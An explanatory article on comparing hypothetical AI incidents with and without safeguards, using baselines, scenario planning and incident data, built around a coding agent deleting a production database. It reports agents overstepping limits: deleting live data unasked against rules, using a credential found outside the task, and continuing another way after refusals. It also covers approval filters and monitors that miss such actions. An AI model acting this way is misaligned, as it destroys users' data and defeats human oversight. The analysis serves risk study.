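# Comparing hypothetical AI incidents with and without controls

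## What it means to compare an AI incident with and without controls

People who want to show why artificial intelligence (AI) needs safeguards often describe the same imagined incident twice. In the first version, an AI system goes wrong and the organisation running it has only its present precautions. In the second, the system starts to go wrong in the same way, but an additional safeguard stops it, cuts it short or repairs the damage. The difference between the two outcomes represents the value of the safeguard. This method requires few resources and can cover failures that have never happened, but it is easy to abuse because the same author decides both outcomes.

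### The terms

An AI operational incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm, or nearly does, through error, malfunction or unwanted action. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, defines an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The term "operational incident" excludes harm from building a system but includes near misses, which matter here because a control that works will often turn a harmful event into a near miss.

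A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect, limit or repair such an incident. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, pay refunds to customers. The agent misreads a change in the returns policy and starts refunding orders that do not qualify. A rule that staff must approve every refund above £50 prevents some of the bad payments. An alarm that sounds when refunds run at three times their usual rate detects the problem. A cap on the day's total refunds limits the loss, whether or not anybody has noticed the problem. A procedure for recovering the money repairs part of the damage. Sorting controls this way is useful because they depend on one another. For instance, the alarm prevents further losses only if somebody hears it and has the authority to switch the agent off.

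A paired scenario describes one hypothetical incident twice, once without a stated set of proposed controls (the unmanaged case) and once with them (the managed case). The word "unmanaged" can mislead, because the shop already has precautions of its own. If a bookkeeper checks the refunds every Friday, the agent in the unmanaged case hands out money only until Friday, not for six months. The baseline is what the author assumes will happen if nobody adds the proposed controls, with existing precautions still in place. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, calls the same idea "business as usual" and warns that this "does not mean doing nothing", since people and organisations go on pursuing their aims with the means they already have.

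Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. In the shop, refunds under £50 still go out until the alarm sounds, and some customers will never pay the money back. A managed case that ends with no loss is probably incomplete.

### Scenario, forecast and experiment

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early theorists of the scenario, described it as an attempt to set out "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged" (Kahn and Wiener, in *The Use of Scenarios*). A forecaster commits to what probably will happen, and events can prove the forecaster wrong. Pierre Wack gives an example in *Scenarios* (1985). In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. A scenario describes only what could happen, so events can't prove it wrong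 in the same way. If the shop's agent never pays a wrong refund, a story in which it does may still have been a good account of something possible.

An experiment establishes what happened under set conditions. The shop could run the agent on a thousand old refund requests with the approval rule on, run it on the same requests with the rule off, and count the bad payments each time. The result would be a fact about only that agent and those requests, and next month's customers may ask for different things.

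A paired scenario is structured like this experiment, with two runs that differ only in the control. But the author writes both results, so the pair shows how the author believes the control would work, in enough detail for others to check each step and object. It is not evidence that the control works. Experiments can inform the individual steps. If the shop has measured how many bad refunds its staff catch, for example, the managed case can use that figure instead of a guess.

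### Why "with and without" differs from "before and after"

A control's effect is the difference between the number of incidents that happened with it and the number that would have happened without it. Comparing counts from before and after the control was added can make an effective control look useless or harmful if other conditions also changed. Suppose a company has 10 incidents in a year, adds a control, and has 14 the next year. Suppose it also doubled the work it gave its AI systems, which at the old rate would have led to 20 incidents. Then the control prevented 6 incidents, even though the count rose by 4. The 14 that still happened are a measure of the residual risk.

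The comparison depends on the figure of 20 incidents without the control, which does not appear in any records. If the true figure was 15, the control prevented a single incident. If it was 12, the company would have been better off without the control. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, which uses two counts, a with-and-without comparison uses one count and an argument for what the other would have been. Critics of a paired scenario should usually start with that argument.

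The mistake can exaggerate a measure's value as easily as it can hide it. David Pannell's *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2007) gives the hypothetical example of a research project on wheat. Yields stand at 1.5 tonnes per hectare and should reach 2.0 by 2020 with the project, but they might reach 1.8 without it because other research groups are also at work. The project would therefore add 0.2 tonnes per hectare in the final year, rather than the 0.5 suggested by comparing yields before and after. Averaged over the whole period, with later gains discounted at 5% a year, the difference is only 0.06 tonnes per hectare. Similarly, if a company installs an AI control in the same month as it moves to a more reliable model, a fall in incidents may be due entirely to the model. The Green Book's term for results that would have come about without any intervention is "deadweight".

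The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA (2024)) define the baseline as the agency's best assessment of "the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". Technology and prices keep changing in that baseline, and the agency tells its analysts not to confuse it with the present. It also says that the futures with and without the regulation should differ only because of the regulation. A pair of AI incident scenarios fails that test if, for example, the staff in the version with controls also happen to be quicker and better rested.

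Even after the year is over, when the company knows that it had 14 incidents, it still has to estimate the 20 it would have had without controls. EPA lists estimating what would have happened otherwise as a persistent difficulty in studying rules already in force, and it acknowledges that such studies of its own rules are relatively rare. It suggests looking for similar facilities that stayed unregulated, where circumstances allow. A company could do something similar by introducing a control at one branch first and using the others as a comparison group.

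### Where the method comes from

One of the two sources of the paired scenario is cost-benefit analysis, particularly of dams. In 1946, several US federal agencies were measuring the benefits of planned river works in different ways, so the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee set up a group to agree on common principles. The resulting report, *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), states that an effect should not be attributed to a project if it would also occur without the project. One of its examples is very close to a modern control. Silt fills a reservoir, and engineers can take measures to keep it out. The benefit of those measures is the difference between what the reservoir yields with and without them. The report adds a condition that writers on AI safeguards could also use, which is that the measures should cost no more than the cheapest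 other way of getting the same result, such as digging the silt out.

The other ancestor is scenario planning. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) traces it to Kahn and his colleagues in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. By writing out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, Kahn persuaded the Air Force that some sequences of events could end much less badly than others. By the time of *Political-Military Scenarios* (DeWeerd, 1967), RAND routinely used scenarios as background for defence decisions, contingency plans and war games. Kahn also saw scenarios as a way to compare alternative policies systematically, which is close to what a paired scenario does.

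The technique passed from RAND to business. Wack was then working for the French arm of the oil company Shell, where planners knew Kahn's approach and tried it on their own market. They combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil trade, into four scenarios. The results disappointed them because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies. Wack came to regard such first attempts as aids to "not action but understanding". To produce scenarios that managers could act on, the planners also had to work out what oil producers, consumers and companies each wanted and would therefore do. Shell recommended the method throughout the group in 1973. The oil crisis came that year, and the scenarios had prepared Shell's managers for its possibility, though not its date.

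The two traditions are hard to combine. Cost-benefit analysts normally want a single baseline and as many figures as they can get, while scenario planners want several futures and have long disagreed, as Millett recounts, over whether to assign them probabilities at all. A paired scenario combines the planners' use of narrative with the analysts' method of subtracting one outcome from another, so the disagreement over probabilities applies to it too.

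### Three uses and three standards of proof

People use paired scenarios about AI incidents to explore how failures unfold, to estimate how much a control would help, and to persuade.

A scenario used for exploring only has to be plausible, meaning that each step could follow from the one before, given what the system can do and how the people around it behave. Nobody needs to know how likely the whole chain is. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise built on an invented smallpox attack. The exercise exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities, which were real weaknesses however unlikely the attack was. In the same way, the shop might discover just by writing its story down that nobody on duty at night can switch the agent off.

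Estimating how much loss a control avoids takes much more than a plausible story. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the number of incidents per year multiplied by their average cost. The avoided loss is the expected loss without the control minus the expected loss with it. A story can be plausible without giving either the frequency or the average cost. The detail that makes it useful for exploring can also mislead an estimate, because each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has six steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, all six happen only about a quarter of the time. The shop needs to know how often wrong refunds of every kind occur, including in ways nobody wrote down, and it needs some evidence of how often the control catches them. Records of real incidents are one place to look. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from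 General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance among the purposes of such records. When there are few records, the estimate should be a wide range.

Persuasion has no fixed standard of its own, so it is the use that needs the most scrutiny. A campaigner who argues only that an incident is possible needs a plausible story, but a manager who asks the board for £200,000 to prevent it is claiming that prevention is worth the money and should give the board an estimate. Readers may not notice when a story that is merely plausible is used in place of that estimate. According to Montgomery and Nelson, a scenario about AI seems more likely the more events it contains and the more vivid it is, although each added event can only make it less likely. The choice of subject also distorts judgement. They cite the finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios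 in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Persuasion is also an old use of scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of Shell's scenarios, proposes that the company used them strategically to answer arguments about oil from the producers' cartel OPEC and from the Club of Rome, which warned of limits to economic growth. A writer who wants to persuade fairly should at least state the baseline and include the same bad luck in both versions.

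### The AI 2030 scenarios as a contrast

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), published by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explores possible futures without estimating the value of a control. It describes five scenarios for the most advanced AI systems, with titles such as "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". The team began with five uncertainties: how capable the systems become, who owns and has access to them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five. "Plausible" meant that the experts generally felt a scenario could happen. GO-Science stresses that none of the five is a prediction.

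A paired scenario changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. GO-Science's five scenarios differ in many ways at once, so comparing any two of them cannot measure the effect of a control. The set also has no managed case. AI 2027, a narrative from 2025, has one of sorts, because developers race ahead in one ending and slow down in another. GO-Science wrote its scenarios "policy off", with no new UK government action, so that officials could test their own policies in each future, which it calls stress-testing.

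An official who does so has effectively made five paired scenarios, with GO-Science's text as the unmanaged case in each. This is a sensible way to find where a policy would break down, but it would be a mistake to estimate the policy's value this way, because "policy off" is not a baseline. GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures, and it says it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Ministers would therefore probably have acted against some of the harm in the five scenarios anyway, and an official who measured the new policy's benefit against those scenarios would also attribute the effects of that action to the new policy.

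## Choosing the incident and describing what happens without new controls

Someone writing a paired scenario first has to choose an incident and work out how it would unfold without new controls. They can start from a real incident or imagine one. The running example below combines both approaches.

### The PocketOS deletion

Starting from a real case answers the objection that such an incident could never happen. In one well-documented case, on 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Secondary reports disagree about who makes the agent and which credential it used, so the steps here follow *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

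The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes should not affect customers, when it found login details that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later the production database, the live one that customers depended on, was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were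 deleted too. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old backup, which let the firms operate again, but with large gaps in their data. The agent had taken a destructive action without being asked, even though Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited this.

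When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The news site Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A language model can give a convincing reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. Most of the account is still supported, because Railway confirms the command, the token and the lack of any undo. But the claim that the agent confused the staging environment with the live one depends on the agent's explanation.

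Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or one environment, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. He also wrote that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database within days, and the news site Tom's Hardware reported that both companies were then working to improve Railway's tools.

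A scenario based on Crane's first post would have ended with the permanent loss of three months of data, because Crane did not know about a precaution that already existed. Customers could not have counted on that precaution. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the same command deletes data immediately and permanently. No one in the thread mentions an AI agent, which suggests that the lack of an undo was also a hazard for people and ordinary programs.

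### A deletion that was probably not an AI incident

The second case shows why news reports should not be used too quickly. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper that a production company gave an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit of the reality series *The Challenge*, and that the agent deleted the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown and a delay but knew nothing about an AI agent.

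Later the same day, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* a denial from TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, who blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore noted that this wording did not rule out that AI played a part. Five days after the first story, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from November into 2027.

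TV4 has an interest in the matter, and no outsider has published an investigation. Still, the only evidence that an AI agent was involved comes from unnamed sources whom TV4 has since contradicted, so a scenario writer should not cite the case as an AI incident. It does support a more limited point about baselines, because the production company's backup failed, and that failure would have been just as damaging whoever deleted the files.

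### What incident collections leave out

A writer who wants more than one or two cases can turn to public collections. Editors and volunteers gather news reports for the AI Incident Database, while the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that produced the incident definition given earlier, runs a monitor that collects and classifies news automatically. Both are good for finding out whether a kind of failure has happened, but poor guides to how often it happens.

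The AI Incident Database is not a reliable measure of how common each kind of incident is. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 109 entries added between February and April 2026. Seven concern agents or workflow tools that failed in ordinary use, and four of those are deletions: PocketOS, the website of a data course, one user's entire hard drive, and a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Deletions are therefore about 4% of the new entries, but the mix of entries partly reflects where an editor looked. Atherton had spent part of those months searching Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed, some of them from 2023 and 2024. Atherton also describes the collection as always a fraction of what goes unreported.

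*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count combines: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. If recorded deletions double in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, companies may have run twice as many of them, or journalists may have reported a larger share of the deletions. The size of an increase also depends on whether one counts database entries or the events they describe. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of conversations behind those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, because some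 entries describe one person and others describe a whole population of users. They treat such counts as a lower limit on the true harm, and they recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100.

News coverage also distorts the record of incidents in more predictable ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors, acknowledges that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large English-speaking companies. The bias can change direction over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public excitement about AI increases reporting, but individual failures may attract less coverage as AI systems become routine.

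For paired scenarios, the most serious gap is the lack of data on near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure causes harm, and recommends measuring the first with logs of failures caught before execution or with companies' own audit data. Newspapers rarely have either. Suppose agents at one company try to delete live storage 50 times and a confirmation step stops 49 of the attempts, while an agent at another company tries once and nothing stops it. Each company will appear once in a public database, which won't show that the confirmation step stopped 98% of the attempts at the first company.

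Individual entries can also be wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of all backups. According to Crane's post, PocketOS had spent the 30 hours waiting for Railway to say whether recovery was possible, and by then its customers were already working from the old backup. The summary also leaves out the eventual recovery and lists the car rental software under real estate. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery. A writer should therefore use collections to find cases and then read the first-hand accounts.

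### Imagining incidents that have not happened

A better database would still contain only past incidents. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on catastrophes from the most advanced AI systems, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, but its argument applies to smaller incidents too. It divides possible events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has yet imagined. An event moves from the third group to the second when someone imagines it, and from either group to the first when people observe it, but it never moves back. Waiting for events to happen would eventually reveal them all, but people would have to suffer each catastrophe once.

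They call the habit of judging the future only by past events the Lucretius problem, a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. The resulting bias is easy to see in their simplest model, which comes from insurance. Total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event,

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. Over one year, the average of this total is the expected loss. The true total covers all three groups, while an analyst who uses only past events adds up the first. Since losses cannot be negative, leaving out the other two groups can only lower the estimate, provided that the analyst has the first group right.

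Suppose a delivery company knows from its records that small errors by its AI systems cost £40,000 a year. Its staff then imagine a failure that would cost £5 million and judge that it might occur once in 50 years. That adds an average of £100,000 a year, so an estimate based on records alone would leave out more than two-thirds of the known risk. Failures that nobody has thought of would add an unknown amount.

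The opposite danger is that a team with enough time can invent endless catastrophes and make any system look intolerable. Carpenter and colleagues reply that their process also restrains pessimism, because it replaces general fears, which have no particular probability, with detailed scenarios. The team must give each scenario a probability, and an implausible scenario should get a low one. The process is modelled on exercises that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sets for insurers. One describes a car bomb at a named junction in Atlanta and specifies the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium and the wind speed. Nothing of the kind has happened there, but the detail allows an insurer to look up the properties and workers it covers in the affected area. Insurers mainly have to estimate losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability. This is much harder to estimate,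 because an event that has never happened provides no record to check the estimate against. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this uncertainty.

In their procedure, an agency writes a scenario and passes it to a separate community of underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with lessons from real events, publishes the result and writes another scenario. Based on their analysis of the mathematical model, Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent.

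There are also practical reasons to have different people write the scenario and estimate the losses. Somebody who has spent a week making every step of a story believable will struggle to judge how unlikely the whole story is, especially since vivid detail makes a scenario seem more probable, as Montgomery and Nelson observed. A writer who also sets the figures can adjust the story until the loss is large enough to impress a board. Underwriters choosing their own events would be drawn to those with a claims history, and so to the kinds of incident that have already happened. A small company cannot set up an agency, but it can ask one engineer to write the scenario and somebody from finance, or its insurer, to estimate the losses without being told which control the engineer hopes to buy.

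### The running example as a chain of causes

A hypothetical company sells appointment software to veterinary clinics and uses a coding agent to maintain it. While repairing the test system, the agent finds a credential that gives access to the production system. It then deletes the live database, mistaking it for the test one, which halts the business. This story is plausible but too vague to be useful, so the author has to break it into steps and state what each step requires.

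| Step | What has to be true | Real precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent meets an error on the test system and looks for a way round it | It can run commands without a person approving each one | PocketOS |
| 2. It finds a credential | Somebody has left a token in a file that the agent can open | PocketOS |
| 3. The credential reaches production | The token works on the live system and permits deletion | PocketOS |
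| 4. The agent mistakes the live database for the test one | Names or settings do not clearly distinguish them, and the agent does not check | Alexey Grigorev's course website; PocketOS, if the agent's explanation is right |
| 5. It deletes the live database | The hosting provider obeys at once and offers no undo | PocketOS |
| 6. The business halts | The clinics depend on the database, and staff cannot quickly restore a recent backup | PocketOS, in part |

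The precedent for the fourth step matters because PocketOS is weakest there. Fortune (2026) describes how an engineer, Grigorev, was using the coding tool Claude Code to update a website. A small mistake in setting up a new laptop meant the automation could not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete, and it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. The confusion came from a faulty setup that people could inspect afterwards, so the step does not depend on an agent's account of itself.

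The company can check most of the conditions in the middle column in an afternoon, and it is better to do so before the board sees the scenario. An engineer can search the agent's machine for stored tokens, look up what each one permits, and delete an unwanted test volume to see whether the provider asks for confirmation. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for two days, the fifth step fails, and the author must find another way for the loss to happen or abandon the scenario.

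The list also shows where somebody could have acted differently. Carpenter and colleagues define a counterfactual narrative as one in which the catastrophe depends on earlier human or machine actions, each with an alternative that would have prevented it. The example fits this definition because an engineer could have deleted the old token or created a narrower one, and the agent could have asked for help. The next section discusses the controls these alternatives suggest.

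The conditions are not independent, however. A company that leaves tokens lying in files has probably not limited their powers either, so the second and third steps are likely to be true together. Estimating each separately and multiplying the results would make the incident look too rare. Blocking one step may also not prevent the loss, because the agent may have another route. If an engineer is already logged in to the live system on the same machine, the agent may be able to use that access without finding a token. The author should note such alternative routes beside the chain.

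### Setting the baseline

The chain describes how the database is lost. The resulting harm depends on how people respond, so the author has to set a baseline for that response. The baseline includes existing precautions, and the author needs to know how they work in practice, which may differ from how they are documented. PocketOS had written rules that its agent broke, and it kept backups on the same volume as the data. It also benefited from offsite copies that its founder didn't know existed.

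The baseline should also include changes already under way. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its system so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. A Railway customer who copied the original incident into a scenario today would wrongly credit a new control with preventing a sudden, permanent deletion that the same command can no longer cause.

Authors most often leave out people's own reactions. When bookings vanish, staff telephone customers, write on paper and search their email. An author who leaves this out makes the case without controls worse than it would be and later credits the difference to the control. The size of the error depends on how long the incident lasts. Nobody could have reacted during the nine seconds of the PocketOS deletion, so assuming no reaction would be accurate for that part, but not for the following day, which Crane and the rental firms spent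 almost entirely on reacting.

### Report 9 and the assumption that nobody reacts

The same question caused a public dispute during the covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which used a computer simulation to compare policies for Great Britain and the United States. In the simulation's unmitigated case, 81% of the population caught the virus, and about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Mitigation, which included isolating the sick and asking people over 70 to limit their contacts, roughly halved the deaths.

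The unmitigated case assumed that governments did nothing and that individuals did not change their behaviour voluntarily. Critics objected that people who see their neighbours falling ill will stay at home without being ordered to. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson supported this objection in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), which used mobile phone data to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring areas of the United States with different restrictions. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained only 7. Part of the remaining fall may have been a response to official warnings, including warnings based on Report 9, and fewer visits to shops do not translate directly into fewer deaths. Even so, an unmitigated case without voluntary caution is a poor description of what would have happened without a lockdown.

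Ferguson and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They called the absence of any controls or spontaneous changes in behaviour "unlikely". Their total would also have been higher if it had included the additional deaths that would follow if hospitals were overwhelmed. And their main argument did not depend on the unmitigated case. They urged governments to go beyond mitigation and suppress the virus, because mitigation would still leave around 250,000 dead in Great Britain and require at least eight times as many intensive care beds as the country could provide even in a surge. However, the objection also applies to the mitigated case, which left out voluntary caution too.

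Later that month, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000, and some commentators took this as a retraction. He answered that the lower figure applied to the strict measures by then in force, and that without them deaths could still reach about 500,000. This was a fair answer to the charge that he had changed his forecast, but it left out the report's qualification that the higher figure also assumed people would take no precautions of their own.

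Leaving out voluntary caution can greatly change a comparison. Subtracting 250,000 deaths from 510,000 suggests that mitigation would save 260,000 lives in Great Britain. Suppose that voluntary caution alone would have reduced the unmitigated total to 350,000, and that adding mitigation would have reduced it to 200,000. Mitigation would then save 150,000 lives, which is still well worthwhile, but the first calculation would have overstated its benefit by almost three-quarters. Estimating the effect of voluntary caution would have required separate evidence, and there was little in March 2020. The paper could have given a range, or stated more prominently that 510,000 was an upper limit and not a baseline.

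### RCP8.5 and the label "business as usual"

Climate researchers have argued for longer about a similar problem. RCP8.5 is one of four pathways for greenhouse gases that they adopted around 2010 for climate models. The number is the extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, in *RCP 8.5* (2011), combined a population of about 12 billion with slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Many later studies called this pathway "business as usual" and treated the gap between it and a lower pathway as the harm that climate policy would avoid.

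Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the label in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally requires coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. Clean energy had also become cheaper, and existing policies pointed to warming of about 3°C by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They objected to presenting the extreme case as the likely result of business as usual, but not to studying it, since the climate could respond more strongly than expected.

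Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, a closer match than any other pathway, and argued that it would remain a good match until mid-century under existing and announced policies. They said it was still the most useful choice for assessing flood risk in 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match was due in large part to land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading below the pathway. Schwalm and colleagues rejected that argument too.

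The pathway's creators were more cautious than many of its users, but they share some of the blame. In their 2011 overview of all four pathways, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues warned against treating any of them as a forecast. Riahi and colleagues, however, had described RCP8.5 as a conservative kind of business as usual. Evidence since then has supported the critics on long-term emissions. When van Vuuren and colleagues designed the next generation of scenarios in 2025, they judged emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor to be implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends.

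The two sides were partly discussing different periods. A pathway can match the record for 15 years and still be badly wrong over 80, because small differences in yearly growth build up. An incident scenario can go wrong in the same way over a shorter period. Its author may describe the first hour of an outage accurately, then extend the loss at the same hourly rate for a week, by which time most customers would have found another way to work. A baseline can also go out of date. Prices and policies moved away from RCP8.5 over a decade, while Railway changed the conditions of the PocketOS incident in less than a week.

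### The unmanaged case in the running example

The appointment company should therefore write down two versions of the future without new controls. In the limiting version, nobody reacts and every backup fails. This shows how bad things could get, and the company should label it as a limit. The other version, the baseline, is what the company expects to happen. The company should compare only the baseline with the managed case.

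Suppose the company's present precautions are a written rule against destructive commands, nightly backups in the same storage as the database, and a separate copy made every Sunday night and stored elsewhere. The agent deletes the database at 10.40 on a Wednesday morning, and clinics start phoning within minutes. An engineer stops the agent by 11.00, too late to prevent any of the loss, and finds by mid-afternoon that the nightly backups are gone. The company restores Sunday's copy overnight. Until then, the clinics take bookings on paper and treat the animals that turn up, but they lose some appointments and a lot of time. On Thursday the system works again but lacks the records from Monday onwards, and staff spend the following week rebuilding them from confirmation emails and payment records. The hosting provider might recover the rest but has not promised to, so the author leaves that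 out of the baseline and mentions it as a possibility.

Even the day of the week needs a reason. The deletion happens on a Wednesday morning because, if the agent works from Monday to Friday, Sunday's copy will be about two and a half days old on average when something goes wrong. Moving the deletion to late on Friday would make the story more dramatic and nearly double the lost data.

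## Describing what happens with the controls in place

The running example now needs a second version of the same Wednesday, with two controls added. The first requires a person to approve any destructive command before the agent carries it out. The second moves the nightly backup into an account with separate credentials, which neither the agent nor anything on its machine can open. Having an engineer simply see the request to delete the live database and refuse it would assume that the approval control works, which the comparison has to examine.

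### Attaching each control to a step

A control changes the outcome at a particular step in the chain, and the author should name that step. Approval acts on the fifth step, the deletion, so everything before it happens as in the unmanaged case. The backup acts on the sixth step by changing what staff can restore after the deletion, which it doesn't prevent. Some proposals don't act on any step. If the company also wants a policy statement on responsible AI, the author has to say which step the statement would change or leave it out.

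Everything the two controls do not affect stays the same, including how long a restoration takes. A copy from Tuesday night is about as large as Sunday's, so restoring it takes about as long. The engineers can start at noon, because they no longer spend the early afternoon discovering that the agent has deleted the nightly backups, but they still finish late in the evening. The clinics lose Wednesday either way. The controls help on Thursday, when the system lacks only Wednesday morning's records and rebuilding the missing records takes staff a few hours instead of a week.

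### Five questions about each control

For each control, the author asks five questions. Is it installed? Does the incident trigger it? Does anyone notice? Do they act in time? Does the action work? The control prevents or reduces the loss only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes 90% of the time, and the five are independent, the chance that all of them are yes is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

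The control works 59% of the time, although none of its five parts looks weak. Raising one part's success rate to 99% increases the total only to 65%. The company needs 99% on all five parts to get a control that works 95% of the time.

Independence means that one answer gives no information about the others, which is rarely quite true. A company that checks its approval settings every week probably also tests whether a refusal stops the agent. If all the failures fall on the same occasions, the control works 90% of the time, and if they never coincide, it works only 50% of the time. The 59% is therefore a reasonable starting point and not a law. (A shared cause, one fault that disables both controls at once, is a separate problem for the calculation of losses.)

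| Question | Approval before a destructive command | Backup under separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Is it installed? | The agent's settings require approval, and no engineer has switched it off | The nightly job ran, and the agent's machine holds no key to the backup account |
| Does the incident trigger it? | The rule covers deletion requests sent to the hosting provider | The copy includes the database, and the harm is a loss of data, not a leak |
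| Does anyone notice? | The engineer sees that the command would delete the live database | Staff realise that data are missing while a good copy still exists |
| Do they act in time? | The engineer refuses, instead of approving to keep the work moving | Somebody who holds the credentials is available that day |
| Does the action work? | The agent stops and does not find another way to delete the database | The copy restores completely |

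Writers tend to skip the question of whether a control would trigger, because in a story it always does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged or leaked files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 52 of the reports, a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the standard deletion command does not block a Python program that deletes the same file. The agent in the running example deletes the database by sending a request to the hosting provider, so a rule that requires approval for listed file-deletion commands would not trigger.

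More sophisticated triggers also miss violations. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that traces where each file came from and compares the agent's next action with what the user allowed. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, or 89%. It caught 86% of the violations that depend on earlier steps when records were complete, and 64% when some were missing. An author who puts 90% in this row is assuming that the control works about as well as a good monitor does under test conditions.

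Refusing an agent's request may not be enough to enforce a limit either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

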